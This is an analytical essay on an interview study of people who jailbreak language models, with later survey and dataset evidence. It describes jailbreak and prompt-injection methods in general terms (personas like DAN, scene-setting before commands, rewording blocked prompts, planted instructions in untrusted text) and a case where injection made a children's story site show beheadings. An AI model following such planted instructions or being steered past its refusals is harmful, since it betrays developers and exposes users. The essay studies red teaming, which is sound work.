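# "Summon a Demon and Bind It": an interview study of the people who jailbreak language models

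## How the study was made, from the winter of 2022 to the 2025 journal paper

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that continues or answers whatever text a user gives it. In late 2022 the American company OpenAI released one such model, ChatGPT, as a free online chat service, and within weeks many of its users were trying to make it misbehave. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 people who did this openly and used the interviews to describe what the activity is, why people take it up and how they do it. The title borrows slang from the scene, where prompts are called spells and models are called demons.

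OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests. Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI tuned the model to produce answers like those ranked highly. Such training makes refusals likely but not certain. OpenAI (2022) warned in the launch post that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that a slight change of wording could turn a failed answer into a correct one. The company asked users to report problems and offered credits worth up to $500 as prizes.

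Users soon found wordings that got past the refusals. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, traces the word to people getting round iPhone restrictions to add their own apps. In one of Metz's examples, ChatGPT refused to explain how to pick a lock, but sometimes did so if the user first asked it to play an evil confidant. People posted screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit. A Reddit post of December 2022 about a persona called DAN ("Do Anything Now") rose to the top of the site's ChatGPT forum, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and other users copied and built on the trick.

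People had attacked software for decades, and machine-learning models for years, but most attacks required technical skill. To fool an image classifier, for example, an attacker makes tiny, calculated changes to a picture. With ChatGPT, ordinary English was enough, and anyone who could read English could judge the result. Inie and colleagues call this the first time in history that people could hack computers in natural language, with no particular knowledge of computing. Con artists had long talked their way into computer systems, but they did it by deceiving people.

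Prompt injection is a related attack on applications that developers build on top of a model. For example, the developer of a translation service instructs the model to translate whatever text follows. A user then submits text that contains a new instruction, and the model follows it instead of translating it. Text from an untrusted source can override the developer's instructions because the model receives both as one continuous text.

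Red teaming means playing the adversary on the defender's behalf to find weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, soon applied it to the public's efforts, writing in a post that Metz quotes, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". The activity had no agreed name when Inie, Stray and Derczynski began their study, and they settled on "LLM red teaming" only after analysing the interviews.

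### Recruitment and interviews

According to the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU), the study grew out of Derczynski's fascination with people who attacked the new models to see how the technology behaved. Derczynski and Inie, both ITU researchers, held the interviews by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people who were most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking (purposive sampling). At the end of each interview, they asked who else would be worth talking to (snowball sampling).

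The interviewers worked from a guide, which is an appendix to the preprint of *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). They asked participants what they called the activity, why they did it, what a success looked like, what was in their "toolbox" and what they did when an input failed. They changed the order and wording of the questions freely. The guide had them say at the outset that they were looking at how people generate undesirable outputs, but they kept a full explanation of the study's aims for a debriefing at the end.

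After the first interview, the interviewers began asking participants to share their screen and try to make a model misbehave while explaining what they were doing. The interview guide suggested targets such as sexist text or a leaked home address. People who are good at something often cannot describe it in the abstract, and a live attempt gave the interviewers specific actions to ask about. The recordings totaled 1,603 minutes, or about 57 minutes per participant.

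### From recordings to theory

The study used grounded theory, a method that builds a theory from interviews or observations instead of testing one set out in advance. It suits a subject so new that nobody has a hypothesis worth testing. Researchers start their analysis with the first interview and use what they find to shape the later ones, which is how the live demonstrations became part of the study.

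Most of the labour lies in coding. The researcher labels passages of a transcript with short tags and then groups the tags into categories. Inie, Stray and Derczynski used OpenAI's Whisper software to transcribe the recordings and did the coding by hand, in four rounds:

- Two authors annotated three interviews together.
- A third author joined, and the three divided ten more interviews among themselves, each working alone.
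- They annotated two interviews jointly, discussed their differences and wrote descriptions of many of the tags.
- Inie annotated the remaining 13 alone.

This produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages. The authors call the tags "messy", and the published list mixes tags like "motivation: curiosity" and "fragile prompts" with "godzilla strategies", "love" and "irrelevant souvenir quotes". They then sorted the tags into 16 categories, with one group left over for tags that did not fit.

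The category "community" is an example of how the authors moved from tags to a theory. In the first stage (open coding), they used tags such as "collaboration" and "shared knowledge". In the second (axial coding), they grouped these with "negative feedback", "sharing own results", "social activity" and "community", and named the whole group "community". In the third (selective coding), they fitted the categories into the standard frame for this type of grounded theory, which has a core phenomenon, the conditions that cause it, the strategies people use, the context that shapes those strategies, and the consequences. "Community" went under context, next to "knowledge management", the ways people keep track of their prompts and results. This placement implies that what the community shares influences what any one person tries. The frame also includes motives and goals, as causes, and a catalogue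 of 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

Only five of the 28 interviews had more than one coder. Inie and colleagues describe discussion among the coders but don't report how often they agreed, and the preprint credits Inie alone with "Analysis & Theory". Another team using the same recordings might well have drawn the categories differently. This matters less in a study that sets out to find categories than in one that uses them to measure something.

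### The 28 participants

Twenty-four of the participants were men, two were women, one answered "not male" and one gave no gender. Nineteen were in their twenties or thirties, seven were in their forties or fifties, one was in their teens and one gave no age. Eight had doctorates. Two had no education beyond high school, one had dropped out of community college and one answered "self-taught".

To protect anonymity, the authors list the interviewees' jobs and employers without tying them to individuals. The jobs include associate professor, penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems at the owner's request), staff prompt engineer, game designer, artist and "inventory at a weed farm". The employers include Microsoft, Google and several universities.

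Most of the activity was amateur. Most participants attacked models in their own time, and formal LLM red teams barely existed yet. But some participants worked on a company's professional red team, where "some", on the authors' scale, means four to six people. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, an article from the chipmaker NVIDIA, where Derczynski also works, likewise mentions security professionals and policy researchers alongside hobbyists and artists. The participants were not beginners, either. "We basically just asked the people who are good at this", Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*.

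### What the sample and the method can support

Inie and colleagues mostly use words instead of numbers to report how many participants held a view. "Most" means more than 14 participants, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6, and "few" means two or three. No word covers exactly 14. They argue that opinions do not come in units. In the preprint, they ask whether one participant who is strongly concerned about the future of society and another who is slightly concerned make one and a half concerned participants. They add that rare cases are as useful as common ones in a study meant to map an activity, because something only one practitioner does is still a way of doing it.

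This is a good defence of the mapping but a weaker one of sentences about what "most" participants felt, because "most" is also a rough count. The interviewers also varied their questions from person to person, so words like "most" are best read as minimums, since someone who never mentioned a motive may still have had it. Exact figures do appear for one question in the guide that the interviewers asked everybody, which was what to call the activity. Six participants said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming", four "prompt injection" and two "jailbreaking", and many used more than one term.

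The authors justify the sample size by appealing to saturation, the point at which new interviews do little to add to the categories or challenge them. Saturation is evidence that a twenty-ninth interview with the same sort of person would have taught them little, but not that they would have learned little from people their recruiting could not reach, such as those who attacked models privately or for gain. The interviews support the authors' other argument, that the public scene was small. One participant put its active core at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". If that is roughly right, the 28 interviews covered a large part of the scene.

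The study recruited participants from public posts and by referral, which affects how to interpret one of its main findings, that the activity is communal. People who publish their jailbreaks and are recommended by other jailbreakers are very likely to look like members of a community that shares. They were also comfortable with publicity, and the preprint's acknowledgements thank 26 of the 28 by name. Inie and colleagues treat open sharing as part of what they are studying, which is reasonable, but this means the study doesn't establish how common sharing was among all the people who tried to break ChatGPT that winter.

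The sample has few women partly because only four of the twelve practitioners approached who were not men agreed to talk. If all twelve had agreed and nothing else had changed, people who were not men would have made up a third of the sample instead of a seventh. The authors suggest that they may have found so few women because the activity involves tinkering, and they cite earlier research in which women expressed less interest than men in tinkering with technology. That might explain why few women were posting in the first place, but it does not explain the eight refusals. Without a figure for how many men declined, we cannot tell whether women were more reluctant to talk.

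The third coder was also one of the interviewees. After the first round, the two original authors invited him to join because they valued his knowledge of "certain societal perspectives". They do not name him in the account of the method, but the preprint's acknowledgements thank Jonathan Stray among the participants, and its list of contributions credits Stray with coding but not interviewing. He knew the activity from the inside, but his role also gave one participant a say in how the other interviews were interpreted, and his own view of the activity could easily have influenced his tags. This risk is smaller because his own interview was among the three that the others had already annotated, and because Inie did the later theoretical work.

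### From preprint to journal paper

Inie and colleagues posted the preprint on 10 November 2023, some ten months after the last interviews, and a thorough revision on 10 December 2024. PLOS ONE published the paper on 15 January 2025. The revision uses the same 28 interviews and 265 tags, so the journal version re-examines material from the winter of 2022 and adds no newer evidence about jailbreakers. In the preprint, the authors had already called their findings a snapshot and said that many of the techniques they had observed no longer worked on the most popular models.

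The most visible change is in the title, from "LLM Red Teaming in the Wild" in the preprint to "LLM red teaming" in the journal paper. The research questions changed too. In the preprint, they were how people define and practise the activity and how they make sense of it. In the journal paper, they are how to define it, what motives and goals people have, and which strategies and techniques they use. The new questions match the findings closely because the preprint had already listed the same three topics as its areas of focus. Rewriting the questions after seeing the answers would be a serious fault in a study that tested a hypothesis. Grounded theory allows researchers to refine their questions as they work, but the close match should not count in the study's favour.

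The journal paper tightened some definitions. In the preprint, almost any prompt that derails a model could in theory count as prompt injection, but the journal paper used the term for untrusted input that a system combines with its developer's trusted instructions. It also renamed "vanilla" attacks "non-malicious".

The authors also added an analysis of the harms that participants had brought up. They sort these by whether the user meant to get harmful output and whether the output affects the user or someone else. For example, a phone scam is intended and affects others. When a counselling chatbot suggests self-harm, the output is unintended and affects the user. The interviewers had not asked about harms directly, and the authors do not claim the list is complete.

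## Why people attacked language models, and how a later survey compares

Inie and colleagues distinguish people's motivations for attacking a model from their goals. They define a goal as a future event that someone can work towards and measure, such as getting a model to print a drug recipe. A motivation is the accumulated past experience that makes someone want to reach a goal. Two people may try to get the same recipe, one because they find it amusing to get past the refusal and the other because they worry about what a stranger could get from the model.

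"Summon a Demon and Bind It" also divides motivations into intrinsic, where people do something because it interests them and they enjoy it, and extrinsic, where they do it to get something else, such as pay. Most of the 28 participants gave mainly intrinsic reasons.

Curiosity was one reason people attacked language models. One participant, P07, would start by wondering whether a model would do something, fall into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" and come out of it an hour or two later. Others had more serious questions. P27 wanted to work out how the technology would affect them personally, and P13 had never encountered anything so ethically grey in their career. Some participants made art and were exploring the models as a new medium.

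Most participants also attacked models for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said P20. Failed attempts could be fun too. P13 wanted a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the Marvel superhero Drax but couldn't get one. P13 then asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their inner feelings, and liked it better than the fight they had wanted.

The third intrinsic motive on the list is concern about harm, which many participants mentioned. P10 wanted the public, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, to stop believing that anyone had these systems under control: "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". It is hard to see why this counts as intrinsic, because by the paper's definition, someone who breaks a model to change other people's minds is using the activity as a means, and would have a reason to do it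 even if it were tedious. The classification matters because the abstract describes LLM red teaming as "highly intrinsically motivated". Curiosity and fun support that description, but concern about harm is arguably an extrinsic motive.

The extrinsic motives were professional and social. Some participants attacked models for a living, and others hoped to. P07, who had also described the trance, said "I want somebody to hire me to do this", so one participant could have both kinds of motive. Many also mentioned social credit. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and said of the resulting tweet that "100,000 people saw that or something". The interviews are a poor guide to how much attention mattered compared with fun, because the interviewers asked explicitly about outside rewards and people may play down a wish for attention.

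### Three kinds of goal

Some participants played games in which they knew in advance what output they wanted from the model. They tried to make it explain how to raise the dead, prescribe human flesh as a cure for a disease or describe how to turn the world into paper clips (a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial aim without limit). Other targets were realistic, such as tax evasion or a methamphetamine recipe. P13 set these games for friends and family, which suggests that they required little expertise.

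A second goal was to create content to share, including social media posts, blogs and performance art. For P11, who used to do improvised comedy, the play included publishing an exchange and then talking to the people who responded.

The third reason, which many hobbyists shared with the professionals, was to discover risks. Inie and colleagues group the risks into security holes (such as leaked passwords), bias, toxic language and untruthfulness. P13 wanted developers to know about prompt injection because it had no fix, so "there are some applications that you shouldn't build".

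These goals overlap. A screenshot of a drug recipe can win the game, attract an audience and expose a weakness at once, so a developer can rarely work out from the prompt alone why somebody wrote it. Some attempts may have had no goal, since one of the study's tags is "goal: no goal".

### What participants counted as harm

Several participants doubted that offensive text, which had drawn much of the press attention, was the most serious risk. P18 accepted that a company needs a polite customer-service bot but doubted that the problem had much theoretical importance. P10 said that people are either racist or not, whatever an AI says, but still thought it important to know whether developers can stop a model from doing something when they try. On this view, a racist answer matters mainly as evidence that the developer lacks control. That is a good reason to keep testing for such answers, but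 P10 gave no evidence that the answers themselves are harmless, and two other participants named the reinforcement of bias as a harm.

The harms participants raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of attacking any system that takes in or produces natural language. P13 described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. Someone had shown P13 the site, and P13 explained prompt injection to them. After they tried it, the site began showing pictures of people being beheaded.

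The authors' list of specific harms, arranged by the two distinctions they draw, is as follows:

| | The output reaches the person prompting | The output reaches or acts on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **The person prompting intends it** | Suggestions of self-harm, methods of tax evasion, drug recipes, ideas for crimes, cheating at homework, leaked personal information | Automated hacking, injury by a robot that takes instructions in English, bullying, phone scams, spam and targeted phishing |
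| **The person prompting does not intend it** | Suggestions of self-harm, misinformation and over-reliance on invented text, violent or pornographic content | Reinforced bias, worse performance for some groups of people |

This list is better evidence of the range of participants' worries than of how widely they shared them. Only ten of the 28 participants contributed to it, and P13 contributed to seven of the 15 entries. Three people mentioned automated hacking, and two mentioned misinformation.

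Intent counts whether or not the model produces anything harmful, so a failed attempt to write a phone scam is still intentional. Inie and colleagues call the person who writes the prompt the actor and the person who receives the output the subject. They avoid the word "victim" because someone who asks for help with tax evasion receives the output without being wronged by it. But this means the left-hand column includes harms that eventually fall on others. For example, a drug recipe reaches only the person who asked for it, but that person may then sell the drug.

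Prompt injection is also hard to classify under this scheme because it can involve text from two people. When a child asks the story website for a princess and a frog, and an attacker's planted instruction produces a picture of a beheading, the child has suffered an unintended harm from their own prompt, while the attacker has intentionally harmed someone else.

The authors compare two cases to show why intent matters. If a person goads a model for twenty turns until it produces something toxic, the output is unlikely to shock or hurt them, because they were trying to get it. If the model reveals somebody's private data after the same twenty turns, the authors see a significant risk, because nobody can predict when it will next produce something undesirable.

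The distinction between actor and subject explains the difference between the two cases better than unpredictability does. The toxic reply reaches only the person who worked for it, whereas the data belong to someone outside the conversation, and a single success is enough to expose them. Toxic replies are also unpredictable, since a model that turns toxic after twenty turns for one user might do so after two for another, who did not want it. P13 reasoned similarly about rude replies. If only the person who provoked the reply sees it, P13 said, "who cares, right?", but tricking a social media bot into insulting other users is a way of trolling them.

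### A survey of ordinary chatbot users

The interviews could not show whether people outside the small public scene had the same motives. Grosse and Ebert (2025) provide some evidence in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024, about a year and a half after the interviews, they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week. They had 906 complete responses after removing people who rushed, failed a quality check or turned out not to use chatbots.

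They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a person's request and, if so, whether the person had tried to get the output anyway. Of the 906, 231 people had tried at least once, which is about a quarter of the total and roughly two-thirds of those who had met a refusal.

Their three reasons were about equally common. Of the 906 users, 14.2% had tried in order to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% to obtain specific information. Respondents could choose more than one reason, and 103 did. Each reason applied to slightly more than half of the people who had tried.

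The survey supports the interview study on two points. Exploration and fun are close to the curiosity and play that the 28 participants described, and here they come from people who were not selected for skill or public posts. But the agreement is weaker than an independent discovery would be, because respondents chose from a fixed list. Grosse and Ebert knew the interview study and cite it for the idea that people jailbreak for fun. Their draft questionnaire offered only two reasons, and they added exploring boundaries, which became the most common answer, after volunteers who tested the draft suggested it.

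The final list of reasons had no option for work, social credit or concern about harm. Respondents could write in their own reason, but only two did, and people filling in a five-minute questionnaire tend to choose from the options listed. The survey therefore can't show whether ordinary users share the concern about harm that many interviewees expressed.

The definition of jailbreaking was also broad. Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to make a chatbot output something it had at first refused, whether or not it worked, so rephrasing the request would qualify. Of the two people who wrote in a reason, one was working on a book with a gory scene, and the other was sure that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Neither sounds much like a specialist spending an afternoon on a single attack. Grosse and Ebert ask whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better. The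 question about jailbreaking went only to people who reported a refusal, so it could also have missed those whose jailbreak worked the first time. The survey is best read as a measure of how often people keep trying after a chatbot refuses a request.

### Wanting the answer itself

In the survey, 120 people said they wanted to obtain specific information. This third reason is missing from the interview study's list of motives. The interviewees did ask for recipes and criminal advice, but mostly as a game, to prove that their tricks had worked.

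The difference is probably due largely to who took part. The interviewees went looking for refusals, whereas ordinary users run into them while trying to complete a task. Inie and colleagues left most casual use out of their analysis, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. Some interviewees may still have had this motive. One of the study's original tags is "motivation: answers", which did not become its own category. The researchers do not define the tag, so it could refer to something else, such as wanting answers about how the models work.

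People who wanted the answer did not necessarily want to do harm. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what information they were after, and suggest that some may have been frustrated by a chatbot that performed badly.

Later studies of online posts describe people who wanted another kind of content that chatbots refuse to produce. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents 609 test prompts built from conversations that members of a Korean forum had with a social chatbot and then posted. Some users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, and the paper also describes a tendency to start sexual exchanges or try to "tame" it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Some posters wanted explicit sexual storylines, and some got them despite the service's filter. Others were looking for affection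 they had never had offline. Such users have little interest in the filter's weaknesses except when it blocks what they want.

Work from 2026 adds two motives. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) argues that people can use jailbreaks to expose suspected bots on social media. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reports that a service called Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to the chatbot Grok to cybercriminals, presumably for profit. Neither source shows how common these motives are. The 2024 survey is still the better guide to how common motives are, at least for the three reasons it offered.

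### The gender gap and the tinkering hypothesis

Inie and colleagues suggested that they found so few women because women are less interested in tinkering, but they did not test this. In the later survey, women were also less likely than men to have tried to get past a refusal (16%, compared with about 32%). Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried.

Some of the survey's other results fit the tinkering explanation. In their free time, many more men than women used chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment. Among those who had tried to get past a refusal, women chose entertainment least often and men chose information least often, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Grosse and Ebert's statistical model, which combined gender with factors such as age and technical confidence, could not predict who would jailbreak.

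Women may have met fewer refusals, perhaps because they used chatbots for different things, and so had less to push back against. Grosse and Ebert do not report refusals by gender, so this simpler explanation remains possible.

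## How the participants worked: shared norms and red teaming as a craft

The participants had many names for the activity besides "prompt engineering" and "red teaming". Three called it gaming, three called it hacking, and three others offered "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues counted at least 18 terms beyond the most common ones, including sober ones such as "fairness evaluation". One participant answered with a picture they had made of a skull-faced figure smoking a cigarette and moving shapes on a wall without touching them.

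"Summon a Demon and Bind It" rejects "prompt engineering", the most popular name for the activity, because it leaves out the adversarial side of the work and suggests more planning than most participants recognised in themselves. P07 compared the activity to "hacking at something with a machete". P28 distinguished prompt engineers, who get a model to do what they want, from red teamers, who get it to do something its creators did not want.

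"Summon a Demon and Bind It" chose the term "LLM red teaming" because of five characteristics of the activity. The people who do it look for limits, have no malicious intent, work manually, work as a team, and need an "alchemist mindset".

### How well the definition holds up

The interviews support the description "limit-seeking" well. When participants attacked a model, they wanted to know how far it would go. They also used models for ordinary purposes, such as finding a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, and judged those sessions by whether the answer was useful.

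The term "red teaming" fits the participants' adversarial attitude better than the way they worked. Inie and colleagues note a consensus that a red team works towards a set target, but they describe most of their participants' tinkering as open-ended.

The evidence for "non-malicious" is what participants said about themselves, and few people would confess a crime to an interviewer. "Summon a Demon and Bind It" responds that its subject is the open sharing of jailbreaks, which excludes attacks kept secret. It treats red teamers as "ethical hackers" who imitate real attackers, so anyone with malicious intent would not count as one.

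This reply makes the claim true by definition. If one of the 28 participants had been using jailbreaks for fraud, that person would not have counted as a red teamer, so the case would not have counted against the characteristic. Researchers may define their subject this way, but "non-malicious" then describes whom the study is about and can't also be a finding about people who attack language models. Openness is also an imperfect sign of good intent, since someone can publish a jailbreak hoping others will misuse it.

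In the preprint, Inie and colleagues supported their earlier label, "vanilla attacks", with a remark by P23, who said that people's minds jump to nefarious uses but that "lots of harm is done in pretty vanilla kind of attacks". P23 meant that ordinary attacks, which don't involve writing malware, cause harm. The remark is little evidence about the attackers' intentions, which is what "non-malicious" describes. The journal paper drops the quotation.

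The claim that participants had no criminal interest also changed in strength. The preprint says none was "apparent to us" in long and frank conversations, while the journal paper says participants had none "according to themselves". NVIDIA turned this into "never malicious", which 28 interviews could not establish. ITU's press release, by contrast, opens by asking about people who use models "for malicious purposes", whom the definition excludes.

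The word "manual" reflects Inie and colleagues' choice to study people who write prompts by hand, though they knew of automated attacks and cite several. One participant, P23, reserved the term "AI red teaming" for manual work. But even among the 28 participants, the boundary between manual and automated work was loose. Some asked the model itself to suggest a better prompt, and others regenerated an answer until they got one they liked, so software did part of the work.

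### Sharing, credit and poor records

"Summon a Demon and Bind It" calls red teaming a team effort because people built on one another's results. P19 described group chats in which someone posts something odd and the others adopt it or bounce ideas off it, "exactly like improv". Performers in improvised theatre accept what a partner invents and add to it, and jailbreakers treated prompts in much the same way.

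The participants were careful about credit. P10 had written a widely read collection of jailbreaks and worried that the interviewers had "the wrong idea" about it, because most of the examples came from other people. Such collections mattered because the material was otherwise scattered in screenshots across Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok.

Professionals learned from the same posts. One participant on a company's red team said they had first used a methodical framework from academic research. For the next systems they "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months, because they needed tools to attack a system that produced text instead of a number. But professional red teamers from different employers also had an invitation-only Slack group.

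Only one participant, P10, reported being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and only once. The critic said P10's post was making jailbreaking "like a new passion" and wished P10 had not written it. This suggests that the community was welcoming, although people who met more hostility may have stopped posting before the researchers looked for participants.

Evidence from the following year shows that not everyone shared openly. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 prompts that users had shared as jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and other platforms between December 2022 and December 2023. Some Discord users explicitly asked others not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of similar prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

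Someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has reason to keep it secret, because the developer can block it once it is public. Someone who only wants to show that a limit can be crossed loses much less when the developer blocks it, and may even count the fix as a success. The open norms that Inie and colleagues describe therefore probably depend on their participants' motives, and are unlikely among people who jailbreak a chatbot to get an answer it would otherwise refuse to give.

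Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in the collection, about 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. The 28 interviewees (the matching number is a coincidence) probably resemble the persistent accounts more than the others, because the researchers sought out the most active people.

Paid red teaming brings problems that an online group with no managers does not have. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, mostly in companies and universities, and traced many of their difficulties to organisational resistance and inertia.

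Most participants in the earlier study kept poor records. P01 relied on memory and notes in "kind of a jumbled mess", and P13's notes were spread over a phone app and a site for managing code. A few were more systematic. P06, for instance, kept a spreadsheet that ranked models by score. Many of the others thought they should have a better system, but there was no public standard to adopt.

Poor records limit what the shared material can show. A screenshot shows that a model gave a certain answer once, but not how many attempts came before it. Someone who saves only the successes cannot tell whether a jailbreak works nearly every time or almost never. P16 described people who do count their failures. They regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and conclude that the model is "12% toxic", but that figure applies to one prompt at most.

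### Alchemy, magic and fortresses

Inie and colleagues use "alchemist mindset" to mean a readiness to mix things and see what happens without knowing why. P19 traced the talk of magic to a joke that machine learning is closer to alchemy than to science, and thought such talk was useful because it helps "to keep yourself honest". Someone who claims only to have cast a spell isn't claiming to understand the model, and is less likely to believe their own hype about what it can do. P19 also disliked the word "toolbox", since people generally know what a tool does, and thought jailbreakers had something more like a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents.

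This defence of the jargon makes sense for people who share the joke. Outsiders could easily take it the opposite way, because a demon has powers and a will of its own, and calling a program a demon may add to the hype.

The paper doesn't count how many participants had this mindset. The longest statement about magic, the remark about potions and the explanation of the paper's title all come from P19. Inie told Dolan that more senior interviewees were more likely to use arcane language, so P19 was not alone. Other participants tried to explain their results. P14 passed on a speculation that models answer sloppy questions poorly because such questions usually get poor answers in the internet text that models learn from. P10 thought that an unrelated context shifted the model's priorities, and added in the preprint, "I don't know if it's right or not". Both held these theories tentatively,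 which is a more modest habit than abandoning rationalisation, which the paper describes as one way of coping.

Participants used several metaphors for attacking a model. In the most common, the model was a fortress, with walls to get round, guards to bypass and back doors to find. In the next most common, it was an object they could push into a corner. They also spoke of steering it like a vehicle or bending it like a material.

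Inie and colleagues take the fortress metaphor as further support for the name "red teaming", since a red team looks for holes in a defence. The support is slight, because "bypass", "safeguard" and "backdoor" are everyday words in computer security that people can use without picturing a fortress. "Fortress" is also the researchers' label, and they list one participant's phrase, "boundary crossing", under both the fortress and landscape metaphors.

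P02 began to say that the developers had put an "ethics layer" on top of the model, then corrected this to say that they had "baked" it in, a less common metaphor that describes the technology better. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse, so its refusals came from the same model as its other answers, not from a separate barrier. This helps explain why a change of wording or setting could be enough to get past them.

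### Prompts that expire and problems without an end

Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. Each attack was largely a new task, because either the goal or the model had changed. Developers constantly updated their models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. "Summon a Demon and Bind It" calls such prompts "fragile" and adds that a specific technique usually goes out of date before the general strategy behind it.

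Later tests support this. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But when they changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompt, its success rate rose from about 48% to 86%. The update apparently blocked particular wordings more than the idea behind them.

When one wording stopped working, it was easy to conclude that the whole type of attack had ended. P28 wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, because the classic version seemed to fail against an Anthropic model. In 2023, the security organisation OWASP still listed prompt injection among the top ten vulnerabilities in LLM applications.

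When old prompts stop working, participants have to rely on experience. P14 relied on intuition and "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Inie and colleagues call this "reflection-in-action", a term from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. A practitioner who meets an unfamiliar case tries something, watches what happens and revises their understanding before trying again. One prompt can therefore show what the model will do and test a guess about why the last attempt failed, and it may also produce the output the person wants.

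In an example from NVIDIA, a red teamer who senses that a refusal is coming may back off or start a new conversation, while one who senses that the model is about to comply keeps trying small variations. If this is a skill, it consists of judging from the model's replies what it is likely to do next.

"Summon a Demon and Bind It" also calls many attacks "wicked problems", a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for planning problems such as those of social policy. These problems have no clear stopping point, no complete list of possible solutions and no second chances, and each is a symptom of some other problem. The first two features fit the attacks, since an attacker stops when the output is "good enough" and nobody can list every sentence that might work.

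Jailbreaking does not fit the idea that a wicked problem allows no second chances. Rittel and Webber had in mind decisions like building a motorway, where every attempt has lasting consequences and planners cannot learn by trial and error. Jailbreakers learn almost entirely that way, and they can discard a failed attempt by opening a new chat. Some of their games also had an obvious end, since a player who wants instructions for raising the dead can tell when they have them. "Wicked" better describes the defender's task, because no number of failed attacks proves that a model is safe.

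People who build collections of test prompts often see the work differently. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 makers and users of such collections, all with a background in computer science. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, where efficiency and breadth matter most. Nineteen worked with single prompts instead of longer conversations, which leaves no room for adjusting to a reply. One of them disliked rewriting prompts, which the earlier participants considered central to red teaming, because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology".

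### Summoning and binding

The study's title comes from P19's account of how to write a jailbreak. The first prompts describe a scene or set a task, which P19 called "the summoning part". The next step is to "will it to do something". A command without this preparation is less likely to work.

The advice can be explained without the language of magic. A language model continues the text it receives, so setting a scene changes which continuations are likely. A request that looks like a plea for forbidden information on its own may look like the next line of a story when it appears within one. P28 said that many attacks come down to finding a context in which the request seems "innocuous".

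"Binding" means making the summoned thing obey, which is what hobbyists often wanted. The professionals wanted "failure modes", ways a model goes wrong. The two can look identical on the screen, since a model that obeys a jailbreaker isn't behaving as its developer intended. A hobbyist is finished when the model complies, but a tester who has to report a fault also needs to know that it is real. P26 wrote the model's hidden instructions, including a secret it was supposed to keep, and could then check whether an attack had worked by comparing the output with the secret.

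### Does jailbreaking take special skill?

Inie and colleagues describe prompting as "artisanship" that depends on tacit knowledge, and say that qualitative research can reveal what "the most skilled practitioners" do. Inie also told Dolan that anyone with a computer and "a decent command of written language" can hack any LLM. Both claims may be true if jailbreaking is easy to start but hard to master. But the study did not measure success, so it cannot show that experience helps. When the interviewers asked P23 whether every model could be provoked into misbehaving, P23 could not recall a failure. P23 may be very skilled, or almost anyone could have broken the same models.

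A much larger study appears to count against the idea that jailbreaking takes special skill. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined whether jailbreak attempts were more complex than ordinary chat. They gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, which covered general chatbot users, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, and two public red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON.

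They sorted the conversations with software that scores text for toxicity. If both the user's and the model's text scored above a threshold, they counted the conversation as a successful jailbreak. If only the user's text did, they counted it as an unsuccessful one, and they classed all other conversations as normal. They then drew a balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and applied 12 measures of complexity to the users' messages, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was to a small language model.

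Creo and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta, a statistic based on pairing every message in one group with every message in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's message scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's does. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that neither group tends to score higher. The researchers treated values within 0.15 of zero as negligible.

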